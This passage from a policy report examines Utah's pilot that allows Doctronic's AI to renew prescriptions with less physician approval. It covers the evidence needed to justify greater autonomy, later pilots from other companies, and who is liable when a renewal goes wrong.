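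For each delegated action, Liu and Liu want a written scope of practice and a safety case, meaning an argument that links the software's authority to evidence from the place where it will be used. Utah's drug list and escalation rules provide much of the scope of practice. The safety case is weaker because the state would be using evidence that so far comes from A2 to justify A3. Liu and Liu also regard greater autonomy as optional. A service could stay at A2 permanently, although the cost of physicians' time would then limit how cheap renewals could become.

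The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, took a related position in October 2026. Its new governance framework requires evidence before agentic AI is given clinical authority, and uses four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). This could allow AI prescribing if the evidence were good enough. In January, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, had told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The two positions are compatible, but neither specifies how much evidence would justify removing the physician's approval.

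#### Later pilots

Utah has since approved pilots from Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). August AI's pilot also covers renewals. Nolla's software issues first prescriptions for acne, so it has to choose the drug, which is a harder selection than Doctronic's software makes. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, explains that Nolla's list contains only treatments applied to the skin. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must also review every case, so the pilot stays at A2. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes a third October pilot, which covers physical therapy after childbirth.

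### Who is answerable for a wrong renewal

Suppose the software renews apixaban for a patient who has developed a bleeding ulcer. In phase one, a licensed physician has approved the renewal and would probably be responsible for it much as for any other prescription. In the later phases, no physician makes a decision about this patient before the drug is dispensed.

The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and anyone harmed can still seek a legal remedy. The company must also cover claims against the two state agencies that signed. The extent of that responsibility is less clear. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody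 has brought them the question. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

A renewal may still carry a physician's name. The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is fair to someone who never saw the case, but it means that the named prescriber may not have decided to issue the prescription. The waiver covers only enforcement by the division, so a patient could still try to sue.

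The patient might have trouble proving what went wrong. The agreement exempts the software from the requirement that telehealth providers keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It does require Doctronic to log every decision point, but the company holds the log.

Doctronic's terms of service added obstacles. When the state reviewed them in May, they included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug monthly would pay $24 in six months, so the limit would be $200. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its later slides list changes to the terms "to clarify liability". But the article by Jaiswal and colleagues, published on 31 August, still described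 terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

Federal regulators could impose their own requirements. According to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article cited by Public Citizen, the software should probably count as a medical device under the law that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, Utah decides whether Doctronic may release renewals without a physician's approval, and the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.
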